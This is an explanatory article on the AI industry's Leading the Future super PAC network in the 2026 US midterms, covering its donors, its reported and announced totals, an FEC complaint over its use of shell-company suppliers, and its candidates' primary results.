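# Leading the Future in the 2026 US midterms: what the AI industry's largest super PAC network spent and what it won

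## What is Leading the Future, and what did it want from Congress?

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that campaigned for the artificial intelligence industry in the 2026 congressional elections. Most of its money came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and from Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife Anna. It mainly wanted Congress to pass a single national AI law that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a spending tracker from the journalist Molly White's newsletter, puts the network's spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Most of that went into primaries, and the network did badly in the November general election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in races where money could have made a difference, most of the spending by the cryptocurrency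 and AI industries' committees supported candidates who lost.

### How a seat in Congress changes hands

Voters usually fill a seat in Congress in two rounds. In the primary, each party's voters choose its candidate, and some states admit only voters registered with that party. The general election follows in November, when every eligible voter may choose among the parties' candidates, as USAFacts' *General election definition* explains. The 2026 general election was on 3 November. All 435 House seats were on the ballot, because House members serve two-year terms, and so were about a third of Senate seats, which have six-year terms.

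Some states hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins more than half the vote. Ten states can hold runoffs in federal races, mostly after primaries, according to USAFacts' *Runoff election definition*. The gap between rounds varies. Texas held its primary in March 2026 and its runoff in May, while South Carolina held both in June, two weeks apart.

Donors often get more for their money in a primary than in a general election. Most House seats are safe for one party, so whoever wins that party's primary will almost certainly win the seat. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in November, and many of them know little about the candidates, who all belong to the same party. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can therefore have a large effect.

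### Super PACs and nonprofits

American law caps what one person may give to a candidate. The cap was $3,300 in October 2024, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that much to each of two Republican senators, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*. A super PAC is a legal way around the cap because it may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, explains in *Registering as a Super PAC* that a super PAC may not give a candidate anything, in cash or in kind, or coordinate its advertising with a campaign.

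The money mostly buys independent expenditures, which are advertisements and services that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat ("vote for Smith") without the candidate's involvement. Coordination is hard to define, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the rule is essentially that the committee and the campaign may not communicate about certain matters of strategy and timing. They can still read each other's public statements.

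Two court rulings in 2010 made this possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations may make unlimited independent expenditures. A federal appeals court then held, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, that individuals may give unlimited amounts to committees that make only such expenditures. That July, the FEC relied on both rulings in *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion that allowed one new committee to accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions.

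A super PAC must report its donors to the FEC. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the US tax code, does not have to disclose its donors to the public, which is why its spending is called "dark money". Election work cannot legally be its primary activity, but *What Is Dark Money?*, by Campaign Legal Center, which lobbies for tighter rules, describes that limit as vague and almost never enforced. The nonprofit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or attack the candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors.

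### The launch, the leaders and the parts

The network grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. It went public on 25 August 2025 with a press release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The network claimed more than $100 million in commitments. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, it listed as supporters the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of the data company Palantir) and the AI search company Perplexity. It planned to begin work that year in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

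Two strategists run Leading the Future, one Republican and one Democratic. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm for Republicans, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network.

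The same split between the parties runs through the organisation.

| Part of the network | Legal form | Role | Must name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Raises most of the money and passes it on | Yes |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic contests | Yes |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican contests | Yes |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favour data centers; first ads in mid-October 2026 | Yes |
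| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Issue advertising and organising | No |

Separate committee names let the network tailor its ads to each party's voters. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative", spoke of technology investment to "defeat China", and never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Viewers would have had no reason to connect it with the AI industry or with a sister committee that was buying ads for Democrats.

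Build American AI does talk about AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million by spring 2026 on advertising to promote federal rather than state regulation. In June 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to fake social media accounts, one of which posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy".

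Even the super PACs' disclosures may have gaps. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that they had evaded transparency rules by paying suppliers through shell companies. The alleged gaps concern where the money went, since the law already requires the super PACs to list their donors.

The Brockmans gave $25 million in two personal gifts of $12.5 million, both dated 12 September 2025. NOTUS and Citation Needed both attribute the money to the couple, and neither reports a gift to the super PACs from OpenAI's own funds. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave as individuals, although the network lists their firm as a supporter. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is legally distinct from the company as a donor, but the political separation is less clear because Lehane advised him on his political giving and Brockman has described that giving as a service to OpenAI's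 mission. Outsiders also can't rule out company money in Build American AI, since it publishes no donors.

### One national law in place of fifty

In its launch statement, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, and to oppose the politicians who favour them. Its more specific demand was a "national regulatory framework for AI", and it said it would support candidates of either party who were committed to one. NOTUS called the phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

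The legal term for this is federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Many federal laws set minimum standards and let states adopt stricter ones. A preemptive AI law would stop states from going beyond the federal standard or, in its barest form, forbid state rules without replacing them.

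A federal law that preempted state rules on AI safety would prevent New York from enforcing its RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, the act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under preemption, developers would still have to publish and report only if the federal law required it.

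In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the barest form of preemption, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the ban, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Massoglia noted that it would have blocked state laws that prohibit discrimination by AI systems, protect minors from manipulation and require transparency for consumers. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove the ban from the bill, and a second attempt to limit state laws failed later that year. The industry's obstacle was the membership of Congress, or at least its members' incentives, and a super PAC can influence both.

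The case for preemption is that a developer releases one model to the whole country, but fifty legislatures can each attach different duties to it. Small companies may struggle to keep track of these duties without the lawyers that large companies can pay for. A big state's strict rule can also become the national rule in practice, because few firms will build a separate product for California, and voters elsewhere had no say in it. Moffatt and Vlasto spoke of a "patchwork of regulation". Others also favored preemption. Just Security reviewed the comments submitted to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan and found that preemption of state laws was among the themes on which they converged.

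The network also made a claim about China. McCune wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and national security. This argument is weaker against existing laws than against the fifty stricter, contradictory statutes that might follow. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents is a small burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, and it is hard to see Chinese laboratories overtaking it for that reason.

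Opponents answer that only state legislatures have acted. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so a ban on state rules would remove the existing safeguards in return for a promise of federal ones. They add that a state can test a rule and correct it, while a bad federal law would bind the whole country until Congress has the votes to amend it.

The strength of the objection to preempting state AI laws depends largely on what the federal law requires and whether it takes effect with preemption or later. A national statute as strict as New York's would replace the patchwork of state laws without leaving a gap, which would address much of the objection. The industry's support for the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws made that outcome seem less likely, because the ban included no national safety standard.

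### The Fairshake model

The network copied a four-step method for changing votes in Congress that had worked for cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz had been among the largest donors to Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, and Lehane had helped to launch it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced further links through Moffatt's firm and described the tactics and personnel as coming straight from crypto's playbook.

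1. Build a very large fund and announce it early. Politicians can see the sum long before anyone spends it.
2. Pick a few opponents and spend heavily against them, so that everyone in politics notices.
3. Reward friends in both parties, which keeps the issue from becoming a partisan one and leaves the industry with allies whoever wins the majority.
4. Wait for other lawmakers to draw the lesson. Most will never face an attack, but each can work out what a vote against the industry might cost.

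The last step matters most, and it explains why the advertisements don't need to mention AI. They are aimed at local voters, who may care about immigration or prices, while the warning is meant for members of Congress, who know who paid for the ads.

Fairshake's 2024 campaign followed this pattern. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost in California's Senate primary. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno, the Republican who unseated Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent crypto sceptic. The industry also spent $10 million each on two Democrats who won, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. It is unclear how much the money affected these results. Porter faced a strong front-runner in Adam Schiff, and Brown was a Democrat defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump carried easily. But the threat of such spending can work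 if senators believe that crypto money beat Brown, whether or not it did. Fairshake also had the money to keep making that threat. By October 2025 it held $141 million, more than it and its two affiliates had spent in the 2024 election.

Leading the Future followed the same steps. It announced its $100 million and set up a committee for each party. In November 2025 it named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Within weeks, Weigel (2025) judged in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack was helping Bores.

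There was reason to expect the strategy to work less well for AI than it had for cryptocurrency. Few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so the industry's spending met little resistance. But by February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported growing concern among voters about energy costs and jobs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a rival group, told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI and "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it". Carson had an interest in saying so, but his point is sound, because the method works best on an issue that most voters ignore.

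### The White House and a rival network

The network's first public trouble came from the White House, even though President Trump also wanted federal rules in place of state ones. In October 2025, White House officials complained that the network had launched without consulting them and could help Democrats win back seats. One told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes", a reference to Vlasto's old job, would not have the president's blessing, and that its donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The dispute was about party advantage and hardly touched AI policy. It showed a drawback of the third step in the Fairshake method, because a president with a narrow majority sees money for friends in both parties as help for his opponents.

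Supporters of more regulation also responded to the network. Later in 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to counter it. Public First favours more transparency from the leading AI developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes the preemption of state laws. Its structure is similar to the network's, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, working alongside one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a third that supports both. In February 2026 Public First announced plans to back 30 to 50 candidates.

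Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave the group $20 million that same month and later said the group could not use the gift for election ads. Anthropic gave in its own name, which OpenAI is not known to have done for Leading the Future. The Campaign Legal Center's objection applies to both camps. Its *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among a small group of donors whose money, in the Center's view, drowns out everyone else in the debate over AI regulation.

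## How much did it raise and spend, and why do the published totals differ?

The network's super PACs raised about $75.9 million from donors and spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates for Congress, based on reports to the FEC. The network announced much larger sums, most recently more than $140 million. The totals differ mainly because some include pledges, some include the nonprofit Build American AI, and some count the same money twice.

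| Figure | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | The network, August 2025 | Commitments from donors |
| $125 million | The network, January 2026 | Money "raised" by super PACs and nonprofits, probably with some pledges |
| More than $140 million | The network, April 2026 | The same, three months later |
| $80.8 million | Citation Needed, running total | Super PAC receipts, with one $5 million transfer counted twice |
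| $75.1 million | Citation Needed, running total | Gifts to Leading the Future, the lead committee, alone |
| $37.6 million | Citation Needed, running total | Independent expenditures in 50 federal races |

### Announced money and reported money

The $100 million of August 2025 consisted of commitments, which don't appear in federal reports until someone pays them. In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to NOTUS, that total included its nonprofits as well as its super PACs. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the receipts in the super PACs' own filings at $50.8 million, which leaves about $74 million that no federal filing covered.

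Some of that $74 million had probably not arrived yet. The network claimed to hold $70 million at the end of 2025. The super PACs held $49.6 million of it, which leaves about $20 million for the nonprofits. If donors had already given the full $125 million, the nonprofits must have spent more than $50 million in about four months. Build American AI had announced a campaign of at least $10 million that would run until spring.

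The next announcement, in April 2026, supports the same conclusion. The network's total rose by about $15 million, to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. But Leading the Future alone had received $25 million in the first quarter. The most likely explanation is that the network had already counted part of that $25 million in January, as a pledge. It had a motive to announce a high total, since the Fairshake method relies on politicians hearing early about a large fund.

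Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC about the network's payments to suppliers, also gives a figure of "over $125 million". The Center may have taken it from the network, but its own list of donors adds up to almost the same sum because it counts $50 million twice. The list has Andreessen and Horowitz at $25 million each, then adds the same money again as $50 million from their firm. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for the first quarter, records a single $25 million gift from A16Z Capital Management, the firm's management company, and attributes half of it to each founder. Without the duplicate, the Center's list comes to $75.1 million, which matches the tracker's figure for Leading the Future.

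The tracker's higher figure, $80.8 million, includes a smaller double count. It adds the receipts of Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission, but $5 million of Think Big's $5.5 million came from Leading the Future. Subtracting that transfer leaves $75.9 million from outside donors.

Several other totals cover more than this network. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, which is the spending of all AI super PACs, including the rival Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $50.7 million for the two networks' combined spending in the primaries. White arrived at $250 million by adding the cryptocurrency industry's committees. The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to both camps, including nonprofits.

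### The donors

Four people supplied about 99 percent of the $75.9 million. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in September 2025. The other named donors gave less than $1 million in total. Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, Joe Lonsdale's company Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission, and Perplexity gave $100,000 to Leading the Future.

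The super PACs' records do not show the second $25 million that press reports have credited to Brockman. The $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans' first $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000 make up the entire $75.1 million that Citation Needed lists for Leading the Future.

The committee's bank balance suggests that another $25 million from Brockman did not arrive in the first half of 2026. Leading the Future began April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to its affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. With another $25 million, it would have had well over $50 million left. Brockman may have pledged the money without paying it, paid it too late to appear in the published records, or given it to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors.

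The network therefore operated for almost the whole election year on money its super PACs had by mid-February. No large gift appears in their records after that.

### Where the $37.6 million went

Super PACs must report large independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, so spending totals are more current than figures for donations and cash, which come out monthly or quarterly. Citation Needed counted 243 of these expenditures by the network. Think Big spent $18.7 million on them, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million.

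The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Democrats, but nothing on ads against Republicans. Half the money went to promote Republicans, and the other half went through the committee for Democratic contests. Building the Future could in principle support candidates of either party who favoured data centers, but the totals match only if all its money went to Republicans.

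All $8.2 million of opposition money was spent against one candidate, Alex Bores. The next largest sum was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan, writing two days after the election, reported $4.8 million for Graham, and late reports may explain the difference.

Six other candidates received between about $1 million and $1.4 million each:

- Jesse Jackson and Melissa Bean, Democrats running for the House in Illinois
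- Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, House Democrats in New York
- Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House in Utah
- Julia Letlow, a Republican running for the Senate in Louisiana

These eight candidates account for more than half of the spending. The other 42 races shared about $17 million, or roughly $400,000 each.

The $37.6 million leaves out a good deal of political work. According to the Campaign Legal Center, Think Big had spent $6.7 million by late April 2026, about a quarter of it on operating costs, including about $600,000 for polling and a similar amount for texting services. Operating costs were about 6 percent of American Mission's spending.

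These figures also leave out spending on state elections and everything that Build American AI spent on issue advertising. In March, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit, was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. The cost is not public.

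### What was left in the bank

The cash figures differ mostly because they cover different groups' accounts. The early balances below come from the super PACs' filings, except for the $70 million, which is the network's own figure. The October figure comes from The Intercept, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and the last comes from WIRED, as cited by Stan.

| Date | Cash on hand | Whose money |
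|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $39.3 million | Leading the Future alone |
| End of December 2025 | $49.6 million | The network's super PACs |
| End of December 2025 | $70 million | Super PACs and nonprofits, by the network's account |
| End of March 2026 | $51.1 million | Leading the Future alone |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million | Leading the Future alone |
| Reported in October 2026 | $34 million | The network |
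| Reported after the election | Just over $20 million | The network, or possibly Leading the Future alone |

In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future received the $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and $225,000 in bank interest. It sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to the Florida committee, and spent about $350,000 on running costs. Its balance fell by almost $20 million in the second quarter because it moved $10 million to each of the same two affiliates, not because of a burst of campaigning. The affiliates could spend the money later.

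Citation Needed's tracker lists the network's remaining cash as $0. This is almost certainly a gap in the data, because the tracker's own totals show that the network raised about $38 million more from donors than it spent on candidates.

WIRED's figure of just over $20 million remaining is more plausible. After the candidate spending and the gift to the Florida committee, about $35 million of the donors' money was left. WIRED's figure would mean that around $15 million of that went on polling, consultants, other state races and similar costs, which is a lot but believable given Think Big's early overheads. If WIRED meant only the lead committee's account, the network as a whole had more left.

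The super PACs' post-general reports, which cover 15 October to 23 November, should settle the question. They were due on 3 December, the day the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). WIRED's estimate is provisional because it was made a month before that deadline.

### The Delaware companies

The FEC's records show how much the network spent on each candidate, but mostly not who did the work. When the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint on 5 May 2026, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid $4.2 million, more than 94 percent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

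Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. The Center found no clients for either company outside the network. Yet between them they supposedly supplied polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and website services. American Mission also reported paying Summit Ridge a $2,500 "bank fee". The Center concluded that the companies were shells that passed the money on to the real suppliers.

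Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. It usually doesn't have to name its suppliers' subcontractors. The FEC set out that exception in a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, on the basis of three facts about the campaign's media company:

- It was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
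- It had negotiated its contract at arm's length.
- It expected to have other clients.

The Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, so the super PACs should have named the firms that made the ads and ran the polls.

The complaint cites earlier cases in which the FEC refused to let a campaign use a supplier to conceal where its money went. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm because the phone-bank company had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to conceal payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her. In a case involving Steve Stockman's campaign, a campaign official had started the supplier.

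The evidence against the network is less direct, because the Center has no admission like Jenkins's. It infers common control from the dates, the addresses and the lack of other clients, and concedes that it cannot tell from public records whether either company has its own officers or employees. That may be enough at this stage, since the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open an investigation.

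Getting the votes to open an investigation may be harder. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against a committee called MAGA PAC. They held, among other reasons, that a committee must name a subcontractor only when the supplier merely passes the money along. The Center considers that reading wrong and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed against the network. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation, so three commissioners who hold this view could block one. The complaint could succeed even under their test if Lantern and Summit Ridge only forwarded payments, but proving that would probably require the companies' bank records.

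There are ordinary commercial reasons to hide suppliers. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. They may also have feared trouble with their own party for working with a network that supported both parties. Whatever the motive, hiding suppliers makes illegal coordination harder to detect. One way to detect it is to check whether a super PAC and a candidate's campaign used the same supplier, which outsiders can't do without knowing who the suppliers were.

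*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the two super PACs said they had complied with campaign finance law. The payments continued, and by late October the network had put more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, about three times the sum in the complaint, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised by Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC has announced no decision, and because it keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, the public can't tell whether it has opened an investigation.

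## How did its candidates do in the primaries?

Almost all of the network's candidates won their primaries. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported in early July that 25 of the 28 had won, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. Jay Feely's win in Arizona later that month made it 26 wins from 27. But many of the winners were incumbents or already had President Trump's endorsement. Only six of the 27 contests looked open when the network spent money on them. Its candidates won five of those, and Jackson lost the sixth, on which the network had spent the most of the six.

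### Why a single-issue group spends in primaries

Safe seats, low turnout and the lack of a choice between parties make primaries good value for any donor. A primary voter who has heard of only one candidate has some reason to pick that one. It is harder to sway voters with ads in November, when most can choose by party and have been in the habit of doing so for years.

Outside groups face less competition in primaries too. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), only the two parties' main super PACs can match this level of spending, and they mostly save their money for battleground districts in November. A single group can therefore be one of the biggest advertisers in a House primary. The Texas Tribune reported that the network paid for nearly half of the advertising on Chris Gober's behalf in Texas's 10th District.

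Primaries also suit a group that wants allies in both parties. In a general election, helping a Republican nearly always means hurting a Democrat, and the White House had already complained that the network might cause Republicans to lose seats. In primaries, the network could support Republicans in Republican districts and Democrats in Democratic ones without affecting the balance between the parties. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, found that the AI and cryptocurrency committees typically spent in the primary of the party likely to win the seat. They often supported candidates who were already likely to win.

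Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI committees' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to change anyone's mind. He doubted this would bring quick results, because new members may have little influence and super PACs don't decide who sits on which committee.

### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the network went "3-for-3" in the first primaries, on 3 March. Gober and Jessica Steinmann won Republican nominations for open House seats in Texas, and Laurie Buckhout won one in North Carolina. The network had spent about $747,000 on Gober and a little over $500,000 on each of the others. All three ran in Republican-leaning districts.

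Two other Texas Republicans advanced to runoffs. Tom Sell won 40 percent of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share but short of the majority he needed. The network had stayed out of that round, then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff. Sell won in May by 66 percent to 34, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous log of campaign filings. In the 32nd District, Jace Yarbrough became the nominee when the runner-up withdrew from the runoff. The network spent about $130,000 on Yarbrough, and the log's first entry for that money is dated five days after the first round.

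The "3-for-3" report was therefore accurate for the candidates the network had backed before 3 March. The network backed Sell and Yarbrough only after voters had made each the front-runner.

The network did less well in Illinois, where Think Big backed two former members of Congress trying to return in that month's Democratic primaries. It spent about $1.14 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won, and about $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner.

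Accounts of the Illinois primaries differ. Brown (2026) wrote in an Associated Press report, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, that the two industries "spent big and lost often". Fox News reported in April that the network was claiming Illinois as a victory, based on Bean's win. Most of the losses in Brown's report were Fairshake's. It had spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Senate nomination. But the network's results were also weak, since it won one of its two races and spent more than half of its Illinois money on the candidate who lost.

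Brown also described Jackson's race as a fight between the two AI networks, saying that Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's Democratic super PAC, spent about $1 million against Jackson. The log shows that the committee amended the whole sum to zero on 7 March, before the vote, so the rival network probably did not contribute to Jackson's loss.

### From Georgia to Washington

In April the network pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in safe House districts: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three won their primaries. Kingston received the most, about $960,000, and in May won the nomination for an open seat without a runoff. When the network made the pledge, Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan but had not yet taken a side in Kingston's race.

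The network spent only $103,000 on McGowan and $590,000 on Flint. The log lists $877,000 for Flint, probably because spending on Kurt Alme, another Montana Republican, was entered under both names. The extra $287,000 is almost exactly what the network spent on Alme.

The network also supported two other Georgia Republicans. Houston Gaines, whom Trump had endorsed, received about $281,000 and won outright. Clay Fuller received $687,000 for a special election runoff, which fills a vacant seat directly and is not a primary in the usual sense. In Kentucky, which voted on the same day as Kingston's and Gaines's districts, Andy Barr won the Republican nomination for the Senate by 64 percent to 28, with Trump's endorsement and $676,000 from the network.

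In late May the network promised $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Trump supported all three, and Fox News (2026) already described two of them as front-runners:

- Julia Letlow of Louisiana was in a runoff against John Fleming, the state treasurer, after Senator Bill Cassidy finished third in the primary.
- Kevin Hern of Oklahoma also had about $808,000 of support from the Public First network, so both sides of the argument over AI regulation could claim his win.

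In Montana, the retiring senator, Steve Daines, had withdrawn minutes before the filing deadline and endorsed Alme. All three candidates won their nominations.

The network played only a small part in Alabama's Senate runoff. Cryptocurrency and AI committees together spent $13.7 million to help Barry Moore, another candidate endorsed by Trump, but only about $330,000 of that came from American Mission.

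After Illinois, most of Think Big's spending in support of candidates went to Democratic incumbents. Ritchie Torres of New York received $1.1 million and beat two challengers. He also had other help, and White, in *Election results*, counted $2.8 million from cryptocurrency and AI committees in that primary. In May, Think Big bought $556,000 in digital advertising for each of two incumbents, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Jimmy Panetta of California. Val Hoyle of Oregon received about $292,000 and won 78 percent of the vote. The main exception was Ben McAdams, a former congressman running in Utah. Think Big spent $1.13 million on McAdams, about half of it in the last days before the primary, and he won.

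Feely, a former professional football player, "won handily" in Arizona's 21 July primary, according to Phoenix New Times' *Gotta love that Trump endorsement* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $616,449 of support for him from the network's side of the AI debate. Trump had endorsed him on 6 January, according to Ballotpedia. In Washington, which voted on 4 August, the network spent $779,000 on Amanda McKinney, a Republican running for an open House seat. All candidates there share one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party.

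Outside New York's 12th District, 18 candidates had at least $500,000 of the network's support in a primary.

| Candidate | Party and seat | Sum | How close was the contest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | D, Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million | Open seat, several serious rivals | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | D, Illinois 8th | $1.14 million | Open seat, several rivals | Won |
| Ben McAdams | D, Utah 1st | $1.13 million | No Democratic incumbent | Won |
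| Ritchie Torres | D, New York 15th | $1.11 million | Incumbent with two challengers | Won |
| Jim Kingston | R, Georgia 1st | $960,000 | Open seat, no runoff needed | Won |
| Amanda McKinney | R, Washington 4th | $779,000 | Open seat, top-two primary | Outside CNBC's July count |
| Chris Gober | R, Texas 10th | $747,000 | Open seat, crowded field | Won |
| Dan Koh | D, Massachusetts 6th | $705,000 | Open seat | Outside CNBC's July count |
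| Andy Barr | R, Kentucky Senate | $676,000 | Not close: 64 to 28 percent | Won |
| Julia Letlow | R, Louisiana Senate | $667,000 | Runoff, with Letlow the front-runner | Won |
| Rob Menendez | D, New Jersey 8th | $638,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Jay Feely | R, Arizona 1st | $616,000 | Not close | Won |
| Jimmy Panetta | D, California 19th | $599,000 | Incumbent, top-two primary | Advanced |
| Aaron Flint | R, Montana 1st | $590,000 | Several rivals, but Trump's endorsement | Won |
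| Tom Sell | R, Texas 19th | $579,000 | Runoff, not close: 66 to 34 percent | Won |
| Joseph Morelle | D, New York 25th | $571,000 | Incumbent | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann | R, Texas 8th | $511,000 | Crowded field, but Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout | R, North Carolina 1st | $509,000 | Crowded field | Won |

### What the ads were about

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the two AI networks' ads often did not mention AI. Think Big told Utah Democrats that McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", a few months after its sister committee promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

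Other ads used themes that already appealed to the party's voters. In Illinois, Think Big reminded Democrats that Bean and Jackson had voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. ArcaMax (2026) quoted an ad for Hoyle in Oregon that began "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". For Republicans, the AI super PACs often simply advertised Trump's endorsement, according to The Nation (2026).

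An ad for Steinmann came a little closer to mentioning AI, promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. But her campaign website had a section on AI and called for less regulation so that America could stay ahead of China. Yarbrough's site also listed beating China on AI as a priority. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told the Tribune that the AI committees were "following signals" from candidates. The candidates put those signals on their websites, where a committee would find them, but the committees left AI out of their ads.

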